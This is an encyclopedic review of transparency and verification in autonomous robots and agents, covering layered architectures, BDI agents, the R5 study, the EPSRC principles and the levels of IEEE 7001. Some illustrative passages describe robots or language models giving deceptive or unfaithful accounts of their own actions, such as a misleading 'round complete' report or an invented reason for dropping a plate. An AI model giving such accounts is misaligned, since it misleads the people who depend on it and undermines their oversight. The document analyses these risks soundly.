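# Transparency, Reliability and Verification in Autonomous Robots and Agent Teams

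## Autonomous robots, agents and the people who depend on them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions in response to input, with varying degrees of human intervention. Examples include driverless cars, inspection drones and household robots, as well as software with no physical body, such as a stock-trading program. People who use, supervise, certify or investigate such a system need to know what it is doing and why, and transparency research studies ways to tell them. This research developed alongside an older engineering concern about whether these systems work reliably and how to check that they do.

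Many machines run without an operator but make no decisions. A welding arm that repeats the same stored movements for every car body is automatic, and an engineer can tell from its program where the arm will be at any second. A robot that patrols a nuclear plant cannot follow a fixed sequence, because a door may be shut or a person may be standing in the corridor. It has to choose its next action based on its sensor readings, so two runs of the same program can look quite different.

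*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives two main reasons for leaving such choices to a machine. The place may be too remote or dangerous for direct human control, or events may be too fast or complex for a person to handle. Sometimes the autonomous version is also cheaper. An agent is a program, in a robot or on its own, that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. An operator is a person who directs or supervises the system while it works.

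Autonomous systems differ widely in how much work they leave to their operators. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe a hospital system called DAISY that suggests diagnoses and tests to emergency clinicians, who make every final judgement. They also describe a drone for underground mines that must retrace its path and land by itself if it loses its signal. They point out that most autonomous systems now in use work within tight limits on where they go and whom they deal with.

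### Layered control

Most robot controllers divide decision-making into layers that run at different speeds. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, explains how roboticists came to this design. Until about 1985, robots usually sensed their surroundings, built a model of them, computed a full plan and then carried it out. Planning took so long that the world could change before the robot moved, and one failed step could leave the robot executing the rest of its plan in the wrong place. Researchers called this "running researcher syndrome" because somebody had to chase the robot and hit the emergency stop. In 1986, Rodney Brooks proposed a design with no plans, in which robots reacted directly to their sensors. These robots were fast, but there is no record that the most capable of them, Herbert, ever completed its task of fetching soda cans in an office without a fault.

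Around 1990, at least three research groups, more or less separately, settled on a three-layer design. In the nuclear plant, the top layer would set the goal of photographing the valves in one room before the battery runs low. The middle layer would turn that goal into tasks, such as driving to the door, passing through it and lining up the camera, and would pick another task when one fails. The bottom layer would run fast feedback loops between sensors and motors to keep correcting the wheels.

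Gat explains the three layers by how they use memory. The bottom layer keeps almost none, so it has little stale information to act on. The middle layer remembers what has already happened. The top layer makes predictions, which take time and may turn out wrong. Speed is another reason for this split. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a planner that needs two seconds may be too slow to prevent a collision.

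A three-layer design became dominant, according to *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), and it is still used, though the software in the layers has changed. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version with a language model or similar planner at the top, a trained network in the middle and conventional motor control at the bottom. In one navigation system, the planner picks a target point twice a second, the network produces waypoints 30 times a second, and the controller steers along them.

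What the layers pass to each other affects how easily people can inspect the system. Some systems pass down a sentence or a path, which a person or a monitoring program can read. Others pass a latent vector, a list of numbers that only the receiving network can decode. Qin and colleagues observe that vectors carry more information but are opaque to monitoring.

### Written rules and trained networks

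A programmer can write a robot's decisions as explicit rules, such as "if the battery is below 20 percent, return to the charger." DAISY follows explicit rules that clinicians specified, and its designers kept its reasoning open to examination so that medical staff could compare it with their own.

The alternative is a trained neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Training runs the network on many examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs are correct. Such a network can turn a camera image directly into gripper movements, but it contains no line of code that a person could read to find out why the gripper moved left.

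Farrell and colleagues treat the choice between rules and learned methods as a compromise. Rules are often more transparent and easier to verify, but learned methods usually scale better, which matters when nobody could write a rule for every way a cup might lie on a table. Learned methods are still unreliable at hard physical tasks. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, averaged a 22% success rate across 42 simulated robot tasks it had not been trained for. The best of the five purpose-trained robot policies they list averaged 19%.

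Many robots mix the two. Liu and colleagues let a language model write the plan for a crew of robots, while a rule-based program checks each step before any robot moves. Giving the language model better information about the robots improved its plans, but the rate of invalid commands stayed above 20%. Adding the rule-based check reduced the rate of false commands to zero in both a simulated crew and a real one. In a design like this, anyone can look up the rule behind a refusal, but it is much harder to find out why the language model proposed the step.

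### Beliefs, goals and plans

One rule-based design comes up again and again in work on explanation. A BDI agent is an agent that a programmer has given explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it is now pursuing). A simplified version of the kitchen robot that Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) describe in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* needs only three lines:

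- Belief: the used cups are on the table, and the dishwasher is closed.
- Goal: the used cups are in the dishwasher.
- Plan: on a request to load the cups, if the dishwasher is closed, open it first and then fetch the cups.

The plan has a trigger (the request), a condition (the dishwasher is closed) and a body (the steps). When the trigger occurs and the agent believes the condition holds, it adopts the plan, and loading the cups becomes its intention. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) explains that in most such systems a programmer writes the plans in advance. The agent then selects among them. It may have conflicting desires, but its intentions must be consistent with one another.

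The agent also keeps an intention as long as the conditions for it last, instead of replanning at every disturbance. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) says this commitment makes behaviour more predictable. The paper also applies the whole scheme to agents that use generative models, treating stored memory as beliefs, and active plans and calls to software tools as intentions.

The agent's beliefs may be incomplete or false, but its reasons exist in the program as separate items. Dennis and colleagues value this design partly because such an agent could explain its choices if asked.

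The person in the kitchen cannot see any of this. She asked for the cups, but the robot left them where they were and went to the dishwasher, although it was closer to the table. It cannot open the dishwasher door with its hands full, but she cannot tell that from its movement.

### What an onlooker can work out

*What Does the Robot Think?* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2016) describes an experiment on how well people understand a robot from watching it. The robot, R5, is a small tracked machine with six built-in drives. It sleeps to save its battery, stops and signals for help when its motors strain, scans ahead while it moves, looks for humans, backs away from close obstacles, and otherwise roams. Forty-five people watched a five-minute video of R5 and a researcher in a pen. They then wrote down what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the researcher was doing, and their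 answers were scored from 0 to 6.

The 22 people who saw only the video averaged 1.86, while the 23 who saw it beside a display that lit up each drive as it became active averaged 3.39. Even with the display, some viewers who had science or engineering degrees wrongly guessed that R5 was making a 3D map of the area or aiming for a black spot in a picture.

The researchers had to discard another question, which asked why the robot stopped every so often. They meant the long pauses when R5 sleeps, but only one person read the question that way, and some viewers thought of the short pauses when it scans the room. R5 also stops when its motors draw too much current. A motionless robot can look much the same from outside in each case. This is the basic problem with inferring reasons from behaviour, since different causes can produce the same behaviour. The study was a small pilot, and people watched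 a film instead of meeting the robot. But R5 is a simple machine, and people would probably do no better with a complicated one.

Designers also face this problem, though the case for that rests more on argument and experience than on experiment. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2016), in *Why is my robot behaving like that?*, complain that the field treats its own agents as black boxes. A robot with a rule-based plan may call on parts of that plan thousands of times a minute, so a developer can know every rule and still not know which one fired. Gat's running researchers also knew their own programs. Theodorou and colleagues want developers to be able to step through a robot's decisions as it runs, the way programmers debug software. Designers are worse off with a trained network, because it has no list of rules to consult.

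### From a British principle to a design requirement

The demand that robot makers do something about this dates fairly clearly to September 2010, when two British public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group wrote five principles, which went online in 2011 and which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published in *Principles of robotics*. Unlike Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which give orders to robots, the EPSRC principles address the people who design, sell and use them.

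Under principle four, designers should not build robots that deceive and exploit vulnerable users, and "their machine nature should be transparent". The worry behind it was quite narrow: a lonely owner would grow attached to a robot toy, and the manufacturer would then claim that the toy has needs that cost money. On this view, a robot may give an impression of intelligence as long as its owner can "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really is. The group found this principle the hardest of the five to word. They left open how to achieve transparency, and wondered about bar codes on robots or a public register of what each one does.

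Some roboticists objected that their applications need deception, for instance when a robot is supposed to make a depressed person feel less alone. Bryson (2016) replies in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that this is a question for experiment. People become attached to fictional characters and to objects they know have no mind, so a companion robot may not need to fool anyone. If experiments did show that deception was necessary, Bryson would then weigh its harms against its benefits. That seems a fair reply, although it doesn't settle whether necessary deception would be acceptable.

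Principle four is about what a robot is and does not require the robot to account for any particular action. Theodorou and colleagues found it too weak, since a technical manual on a website would arguably satisfy it, leaving the user to find, read and understand the manual. They argued that the robot itself should report its goals, progress, sensor readings, reliability and errors, in real time and in a form people can understand. In their example, a patient may refuse help from a care robot out of distrust, or trust it too much and keep using it after it has broken down. They concede that transparency could make some robots less useful, such as companions for children.

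Wortham and colleagues call transparency a "fundamental design requirement" in the subtitle of their paper on R5. People form mental models of whatever they deal with, but they learned to do so among humans and other animals, and a machine may not behave like either. Someone with a wrong model of a machine can be deceived or hurt. Those who build machines should therefore make them understandable, especially in care homes and hospitals, where users may be vulnerable. Wortham (2020) later developed this argument in a book, *Transparency for Robots and Autonomous Systems*.

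The R5 paper also calls the need for a good mental model "orthogonal" to verification. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do, while validation checks that the specified system is the one its users need. R5 could pass every test of its six drives and some viewers would still think it was drawing a map.

Alan Winfield, another member of the 2010 group, argued in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017) that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. The owner of a care robot should be able to ask it why it just did something and get an answer she can understand. A safety certifier needs technical details and test results, and an accident investigator needs a log like the one kept by an aircraft's flight recorder. Lawyers and the wider public have different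 needs. Winfield was writing as work began on IEEE P7001, a project to set measurable levels of transparency for each of these groups.

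## What transparency means

Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, making it the most common principle. But the guidelines differ on what it means. An expert group of the European Commission used the term for a mix of traceability, explainability and communication. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used it for a way to understand and challenge the outcomes of a system's decisions. Winfield and colleagues doubt that any ethical value can have a definition that everyone accepts, so they wrote one specifically for the IEEE P7001 standard.

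### The definition in IEEE P7001

In the draft standard, transparency is a transfer of information to a stakeholder, who may be a user, a bystander, a safety certifier, an accident investigator or a lawyer. The information can come from the autonomous system itself or from the people who designed it. It must be honest, relevant to the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and presented in a form and at a level of abstraction that are meaningful to the stakeholder. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has since published the standard as IEEE 7001-2021, and IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* recommends it to designers and operators.

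"Transfer" means that the information has to reach somebody. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* (Alonso and de la Puente, 2018) quotes an earlier IEEE wording, which required only that people could discover how and why a system acted as it did. A record that took an expert six months to decode would meet that wording, but it would not meet the P7001 wording until somebody had decoded it. Designers count as a source because a robot is one part of a larger system of people and machines, and some useful information, such as the reasons for a design decision, was never inside the robot. A robot with no screen or voice can therefore be transparent to a certifier who has its test reports.

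Winfield and colleagues also want the stakeholder to be able to ask about a single moment, a longer period or the general principles by which the system decides. The questions can be about a past accident as well as what the robot is doing now.

The honesty condition excludes both false and deceptive information, and a report can be one without being the other. Suppose a hospital robot skips a ward because its battery is low. If it reports that the ward was locked, the report is false. If its software drops the ward from the list and it then reports "round complete", the report may be literally true and still deceive the nurse. A faulty sensor can also make a robot pass on a false reading when nobody meant to mislead anyone. That report also fails the condition, since Winfield and colleagues exclude false information without mentioning motive.

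The condition about causes excludes honest but irrelevant information. A robot that turns left and displays its temperature and serial number has not explained the turn. The information need not list every cause, however. Winfield and colleagues accept that an explanation may leave an action partly opaque, and their definition does not specify how much information is enough.

The last condition exists because people differ in what they can use. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017), in *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, cite a field study in which people without a technical background neither understood nor remembered information from sensors, although they could grasp basic ideas about machine learning. A developer calibrating the same robot needs those readings. Theodorou and colleagues suggest a task progress bar for lay users and, for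 swarms, a display that treats all the robots as one and gives averages. They hypothesize that the right level of detail depends on the user, the type of robot and its purpose.

This condition can conflict with the one about causes. A progress bar stuck at 60 percent is easy to read but doesn't show why the robot has stopped.

### Other meanings of the word

A toy bear that says it is a robot when it starts up satisfies the British principle about machine nature, even if nobody can find out why it keeps crawling under the sofa. Winfield and colleagues kept this idea in the draft standard as the basic requirement for bystanders. People should be unlikely to mistake the system for anything else, and it should identify itself at the start of an interaction. This requirement fits their own definition of transparency only loosely, because a bystander who knows that a program controls the robot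 understands something about the causes of its behaviour in general, but very little about any one action.

Theodorou and colleagues want people to be able to inspect a robot's decisions as it makes them, and they reject two narrower meanings of transparency from earlier research. In the first, a system is transparent if it reports how prone it is to error in a given context. In the second, it is transparent if it alerts people when it behaves unexpectedly, as did a robot that Kim and Hinds tested in 2006. Theodorou and colleagues object that this second design may just replace one black box with another, since a robot may fail to detect its own misbehaviour, though they concede that recognising a fault is often easier than diagnosing it. They object mainly that both meanings cover only exceptional moments, while a robot makes ordinary decisions all day.

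A manufacturer who answered owners' questions by letter a week later might satisfy the P7001 definition but would not satisfy Theodorou and colleagues.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, widens the range of things that a robot should disclose. Lyons, then at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, begins with "robot-to-human" transparency, which is what the robot conveys about itself and its surroundings. It has four parts:

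- The intentional model covers the robot's purpose and its general rules for dealing with people, including whether it might ever override an order.
- The task model covers its current task, goals, progress, capabilities and errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers what it has registered about terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

In Lyons's example, a search-and-rescue robot hovers over one spot for a long time. A supervisor who knows the robot's current task can leave it alone if it is checking a victim for signs of life, or suspect a fault if it is supposed to be flying back to base. If the robot also warns that its sensors detect life signs less reliably in mountains, the supervisor might send a human search party. Knowing the robot's analytical model helps when an input becomes unreliable. For example, someone who knows that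 the robot combines satellite images with data from ground sensors can take over the steering if they learn that an enemy has compromised the ground sensors.

Lyons then adds "robot-of-human" transparency, in which the robot shows people what it has registered about them, including their workload, emotions and fatigue, and who is responsible for which task. A car might detect that its driver is drowsy, sound a warning and take control if she does not respond. The information still travels from the machine to the person, but the account is two-way because the robot and the human each need to understand the other.

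The P7001 definition covers part of this. It applies if the car takes the wheel because it has classed the driver as asleep, since that classification is a cause of the action. If the car estimates the driver's mood but never acts on the estimate, Lyons would still want the car to show it, but a strict reading of the P7001 definition would not require this. Lyons proposes the model without testing it, so whether the extra disclosure helps anyone is an open question. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, call a robot's ability to read people "human awareness" and reserve "transparency" for how well people can understand the robot.

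Some definitions of transparency include the result it is meant to produce. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) quotes Tulli and colleagues' definition of transparency as "an appropriate mutual understanding and trust that leads to effective collaboration". This definition cannot be used to test whether transparency improves collaboration, because a robot that failed to improve it would not count as transparent.

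Transparency has nearly the opposite meaning in work on exoskeletons and remotely operated arms. Alonso and de la Puente explain that a wearable robot is mechanically transparent if it follows the wearer's movements without resistance she can feel. Ideally, she doesn't notice the machine, and she may know nothing about how it works.

### Neighbouring terms

In P7001, explainability is the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making, so it is a part of transparency. A care robot that answers "why did you do that?" in a plain sentence is explainable to its patient. A time-stamped record of its motor commands may make the robot transparent to an accident investigator but not to the patient.

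Interpretability usually refers to something more technical than explanation. Mazzola and colleagues use the term for revealing the inner workings of the AI models that govern a robot, in more detail than an explanation needs. Suppose a trained network moves a gripper to the left. "I was avoiding the glass" would be an explanation. The network would be interpretable if an engineer could also trace how the edge of the glass in the camera image changed the numbers inside the network and so moved the gripper.

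Predictability and legibility describe how a robot's behaviour looks to an observer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) defined predictability by an inference from goal to movement, and legibility by the reverse. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal expects, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

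A robot arm reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together can move predictably or legibly. The predictable path is direct, but at first it looks almost the same as reaching for the left-hand cup. The legible path swings out to the right. It is longer, but a person beside the arm can tell sooner which cup it will pick up.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, give the mathematics. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, so the predictable path ξ is the one with the lowest cost C, where cost is half the squared velocity added up over the whole movement:

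C[ξ] = ½ ∫ ξ′(t)² dt

For legible motion, the planner also needs a model of how the onlooker guesses the robot's goal. For each possible goal, it adds the effort of the path so far to the least effort needed to finish from there, then subtracts the least effort needed to reach that goal from the start. The result, d, is the size of the detour the robot would have made if that were its goal. The onlooker's probability for the goal is proportional to e^(−d) multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand. If d is 0.1 for the right-hand cup and 2 for the left-hand one, and both seemed equally likely beforehand, the onlooker should be about 87 percent sure of the right-hand cup. The legible planner chooses the path that keeps the probability of the true goal as high as possible on average, giving more weight to the early part of the movement.

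The researchers then had 18 people fill tea orders with a robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. People worked better with predictable motion than with "functional" motion, which only has to reach the cup without a collision, and they worked best with legible motion. The comparison is a little biased against functional motion, because the researchers deliberately picked the least legible functional path from a small set. Participants also rated the legible motion as more predictable, apparently because they found it easy to work with. This effect disappeared in a follow-up where they did not have to infer the robot's goal. People can therefore confuse legibility with predictability when they rate motion, even though the two have separate formulas.

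Neither kind of motion shows why the robot is acting. A person beside the legible arm can tell which cup it is reaching for, but not why it needs that cup.

Other researchers use these words differently. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, call a plan "explicable" if it matches the onlooker's expectations, and "predictable" once she can see only one way for the robot to finish it. In their example, a robot takes a detour because its protruding arm might hit a wall. An onlooker who doesn't know about the arm finds the detour inexplicable, but once the robot has set off on it she can predict the rest. They also equate the legibility of a robot's goal with the transparency of its plan. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) extends legibility to any robot message that people interpret correctly, whether through motion or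 lights.

Researchers don't agree on the broader terms either. According to *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), they often use interpretability, understandability and transparency as synonyms for explainability. *Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU's AI Act, puts explainability and interpretability under transparency. *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (2025) treats explainability as the wider concept, covering what a robot does, how it does it and why. Transparency there mostly covers what the robot does and how, from which people can infer why.

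The June 2026 workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* acknowledges that universally accepted definitions of these terms "are yet to be found". It describes transparency as a quality of a system and explainability as a capability, and suggests that transparency enables explainability. On that view, readable beliefs and goals would make a BDI agent transparent, and a component that turned them into sentences would make it explainable. Under P7001, those sentences would be a form of transparency. ISO's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) instead classifies the information that different stakeholders may need.

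The disagreement does little harm as long as writers state which meaning they intend. It becomes a problem when someone compares results, because one experiment on "transparency" may have tested the path of a robot's arm while another tested a written explanation.

### Five hard cases

Suppose a warehouse robot keeps a complete log of its sensor readings and decisions in a format that nobody can decode. The log is honest and records the causes of the robot's behaviour, but the robot isn't transparent under P7001 because the log's form isn't meaningful to anyone. If an investigator obtains software that decodes the log, the robot becomes transparent to her, even though it hasn't changed. The P7001 working group discussed whether a plain log should be enough or whether people need the information in context, for instance as an explanation. Some context would help most readers, but the system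 would then be interpreting its own behaviour, which could add bias or error.

A fluent but false explanation has the opposite fault. Suppose a kitchen robot drops a plate because its gripper slipped, but a language model attached to the robot generates the explanation that the plate was too hot to hold. The owner can understand this explanation, and it is plausible, but it is not faithful because it does not name the factors that produced the action. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations from language models can be convincing without reflecting the system's internal reasoning, though they rely on other people's work for this and ran no experiment. The owner cannot detect the fault from the explanation alone, so somebody has to compare it with what happened inside the robot.

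The third case is a robot that behaves predictably for reasons nobody can find out. Alonso and de la Puente quote a definition by Miller under which transparency is "essentially the opposite of unpredictability". A hospital delivery robot might always wait for thirty seconds at the same corner. The staff plan around the wait, so the robot is transparent in this respect under Miller's definition. Under P7001 it is not, because nobody has received information about the cause. The P7001 classification seems better, since staff who don't know why the robot waits can't tell whether it will still wait after someone moves the linen trolley. A robot can also be transparent but unpredictable. If a security robot tells its supervisor that it chooses its patrol route at random, she knows the cause of its next turn but can't predict which way it will turn.

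It is harder to judge whether publishing a neural network's weights, which are its adjustable numbers, makes a robot transparent. Winfield and colleagues ask whether something is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behaviour, but they leave the question open. The weights are accurate and are certainly among the causes of the robot's behaviour. But nobody can read from millions of numbers why the gripper moved left, so the weights alone fail the condition about form for practically every stakeholder. There are still good reasons to publish them, since researchers can then run their own tests and better methods may one day make the numbers readable, but this doesn't help an owner who wants to know today why the gripper moved. The same robot can still be transparent in other respects, for example to a certifier who receives an account of its training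 data. Winfield and colleagues therefore regard deep networks as a problem for explainability at least, though not necessarily for transparency in general.

In the last case, a care robot truthfully tells a patient that it stopped because "lidar confidence fell below threshold". A technician would understand this but the patient doesn't, so the robot's maker cannot call it transparent without saying to whom. It is less clear whether an explanation has to suit this particular patient or patients in general. The residents of one care home may include a retired engineer and a person with dementia, and P7001 counts both as users. If the test applied to each person, a robot's transparency would depend on who was in the room, which is awkward for a standard. If it applied to the group, some residents would get explanations they couldn't use.

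### Privacy and security

To explain its actions, a robot has to store information about them, and much of this information concerns people. Theodorou and colleagues warn that hackers may target stored sensor data and that companies and governments may use it to profile users. Winfield and colleagues imagine a robot teddy bear whose explanations reveal personal details about the child who owns it. Lyons's proposal adds to the problem, because a robot has to monitor people for fatigue or fear before it can report either. But a person who learns that a robot is monitoring her can object.

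Theodorou and colleagues reply that developers should secure the data and give users a clear overview of what the robot collects and how it uses it. Winfield and colleagues add that a system can disclose how it protects information without disclosing the information. For example, a medical system could show that it encrypts patient records and limits who can see them. Designers can also avoid recording personal data. In one of Winfield and colleagues' worked examples, a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals logs its high-level decisions but no personal data.

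That works for a vacuum cleaner, but a care robot that refuses to hand over a second dose of medicine can hardly explain the refusal without mentioning the first dose. The definition concerns a transfer to a particular stakeholder, so the robot can meet it by showing the patient the explanation on a screen instead of reading it aloud in front of her visitors.

Winfield and colleagues note that a lack of transparency is often the first line of defence against attackers. Theodorou and colleagues answer that "security through obscurity is no security", and add that a live view of a robot's goals can expose an attack, such as one that makes an autonomous weapon target its own side. The maxim is sound advice about software, which should withstand attackers who know how it works. It is less convincing about a robot's plans, because a guard robot that displays its next stop helps a burglar even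 if its code is secure.

Chakraborti and colleagues show that hiding a goal is the legibility problem in reverse. A legible plan leaves an onlooker with as few possible goals as it can, while a private plan keeps many possible. They call a plan secure if it also looks the same whichever of those goals the robot has, so that an adversary who reruns the planning program with each goal learns nothing about which one is real. For example, a robot carrying cash to one of three banks might follow the same visible route whichever bank it is going to, and turn off only where nobody can see it.

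The P7001 definition allows this, because a burglar is not among its stakeholders. The guard robot can hide its route from the street, send it to a supervisor over a private channel and keep a log for investigators. Passers-by are stakeholders, and a robot may not be able to tell them from burglars, but the draft requires much less for them, mainly that the robot identify itself and tell them about the data it records. Winfield and colleagues do not claim to have removed the conflict. They suggest that designers use an ethical risk assessment, a structured review of the harms the robot might cause, to help decide how much to disclose and to whom.

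## Transparency as a testable requirement

A testable standard needs questions with yes-or-no answers, and "is this robot transparent?" doesn't have one. IEEE 7001-2021, the published form of P7001, replaces it with smaller questions, such as whether the robot comes with a manual that describes its behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that transparency is not a single physical property like energy consumption, but it still has recognisable levels. After an accident, an investigator may be unable to discover anything, may have a detailed timeline of what led up to it, or may have something in between.

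The working group turned such steps into a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most anyone could achieve). Users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses each have their own version. Each level is defined by a property, and an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has it. The group chose five levels as a compromise between fine detail and differences people could tell apart.

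They also had to decide whether to describe existing robots or ask for something better. Level 1 contains measures that a well-designed robot would already have or could easily add. The higher levels are harder to meet, and some depend on techniques that were still research topics in 2021.

### The levels for each group

The draft sets these levels for the users of a robot:

| Level | What the robot's maker must provide | Example for a care robot |
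|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A page on what the robot does when its battery runs low |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A screen on which the user moves a simulated patient and watches the robot react |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function that explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text | "I stopped because you were standing in the doorway." |
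| 4 | A "what would you do if...?" function | "If you fell, I would call the nurse." |
| 5 | Not defined | |

At Level 3, the robot can explain one past action. At Level 4, the user can ask about situations that have not happened yet, so before a patient depends on the robot, she can find out what it would do if she forgot her medicine. Winfield and colleagues judged both levels to be beyond the state of the art in robotics, although they note that SHRDLU, a language program from 1972, could answer "why did you do that?" SHRDLU had little to explain because it worked in a tiny simulated world of blocks.

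The levels for users do not build on one another. A maker may supply the simulation instead of the manual, and a robot that answers "why" questions meets level 3 even if it has no manual. An assessor therefore has to list every level the robot meets, because a buyer cannot tell from "level 3" alone whether the robot comes with a manual.

Certifiers need at least a technical specification and evidence of how the maker verified and validated the system. Level 3 adds a high-level model of the robot, such as a simulation. Higher levels may require the source code, the test measures and anything else certifiers need to repeat the checks themselves. If the system learns, they also need to know what its training data contained and where that data came from.

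The levels for the public first require a robot to identify itself as a machine, then require warnings and information about the data it collects. The levels for investigators concern what the robot records. The levels for lawyers mostly concern the company rather than the robot. They depend on whether the company has certified quality management, has carried out an ethical risk assessment, has procedures for ethical governance and keeps audit trails of all three.

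### Two fictional products

An assessor can apply the levels to a finished product, and a designer can use them to write requirements for a new one. The standard calls the first process a System Transparency Assessment and the second a System Transparency Specification. Winfield and colleagues illustrate each with an invented product.

The assessment covers RoboTED, the robot teddy bear. It connects to the internet, talks through a chatbot, recognises faces with cameras in its eyes, and shuffles and crawls on motorised limbs. An earlier ethical risk assessment found that a child might become addicted to the bear or believe that it cares for them, and that parents might trust it too much. It also found that the bear kept no record of events, so accidents would be almost impossible to investigate. The transparency assessment assumes that the maker has since added a data recorder.

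RoboTED meets levels 1 and 2 for users. Its manual warns parents about addiction, deception and over-trust, and explains how to guard against hackers and check that personal data has been deleted. Parents and children can also use an interactive online guide. The bear meets level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it starts up or wakes. It meets level 2 for certifiers because it has a certificate under the European safety standard for electric toys, and its maker can supply descriptions of the system and how it was validated. It also meets level 2 for investigators because of the recorder, and for lawyers because of the risk assessment.

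The assessment also shows that a child cannot ask the bear why it did something. Its score of only 1 for the public is more worrying, because the bear's eyes are cameras and could film any visiting child. The next level would require its maker to tell these visitors about the data it stores.

The specification is for a robot vacuum cleaner. A company called nextVac sells these cleaners for homes and wants to build one for hospitals, clinics and elder-care homes. It first visits such places and talks to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. Then it writes the transparency specification, which feeds into the product specification, and assesses the result for ethical risks. The company repeats the cycle until the design is feasible, suits its customers and deals with the risks.

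| Group | RoboTED: levels met | nextVac cleaner: levels required |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| General public | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | 3 |
| Accident investigators | 2 | 3 |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | 4 |

The cleaner needs a full manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive guide for operators and facilities managers. It will use lights and sounds to show people nearby what it is doing, and visible cues to show where its sensors are. Certifiers will get a simulation of the robot as well as the documents. The transparency requirement for lawyers is high partly because nextVac can meet it easily, as the company already has certified quality management and ethical governance.

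nextVac also has to justify the levels it leaves out. It decides against "why" and "what if" functions because the robot will have only a few behaviours, which the lights and sounds will indicate, and so should not need a complex interface. It does without the top two levels for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Winfield and colleagues see value in making designers justify such omissions explicitly.

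The reason about the interface is not entirely convincing, because R5 also had few behaviours, yet people who watched it without a display understood little of what it was doing. nextVac's lights should help, as R5's display did. But a nurse cannot tell from a light that means "stopped" whether the cleaner is waiting for her to pass or has jammed a brush, and she may want to know before she pushes it aside. A "why" function might be excessive for such a simple robot, but nextVac could find out by testing the lights with a few nurses.

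### What "compliant" means

A system complies with the draft if it meets at least level 1 for at least one group. A company that supplied a suitable manual could therefore call its robot compliant even if the robot recorded nothing and the company refused to show certifiers any documents. Winfield and colleagues expected practically every robot of the time to come with a manual already. The manual has to describe how the robot behaves in different circumstances, so instructions for charging the battery would not be enough, but the requirement is still easy to meet.

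They call it "misleading" to state only that a system is compliant, and want the maker to publish the full assessment, with each group's result and the evidence behind it. The groups are independent, so a high level for one implies nothing about the others, and no formula combines the results into an overall grade. An average would hide important gaps, such as the lack of a data recorder in a robot with an excellent manual.

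The standard does not fix how much transparency is enough, either. Level 1 for one group may be adequate for a harmless product in a confined setting, while a safety-critical robot would normally need much more. Winfield and colleagues recommend that makers decide with an ethical risk assessment, for which the British standard BS 8611 provides a method. The weakness is that the maker will often assess the risk, choose the levels and report that the product has met them.

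### The published standard

The worked examples predate the final standard. Winfield and colleagues describe a June 2020 draft and shorten its definitions to fit robots. IEEE approved the final text on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022, so a maker who wants to claim a level needs the published wording. The substance may also differ, since IEEE describes five levels for every group, from minimally acceptable to stringent, whereas the draft left level 5 for users undefined.

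IEEE's published scope for the standard includes any autonomous system that could directly cause physical, psychological, societal, economic, environmental or reputational harm, and also considers indirect harm. It covers the engineering process and how subsystems interact within a system, but not how transparent one system is to another. The standard's general principle is that people should always be able to understand how and why a system behaved as it did. A robot at level 1 for a single group would fall far short of this principle.

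The text does not seem to have changed since. In December 2025 IEEE listed the standard as active and its working group as having no current project, and in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's online store listed no amendments or corrections to it. IEEE retires standards that go ten years without a revision, so a revision is not formally urgent. But the drafters had hoped that more specific standards would grow out of this one, for instance on driverless cars or healthcare, and the working group lists none.

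There also seem to be no published assessments of real robots, although researchers cite the standard and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes both processes. Companies may have done some privately, and IEEE's certification programme, CertifAIEd, includes transparency among its subjects. Without public examples, though, nobody can tell whether two assessors would give the same robot the same levels, and the standard's claim to objectivity depends on their agreement.

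### Features and understanding

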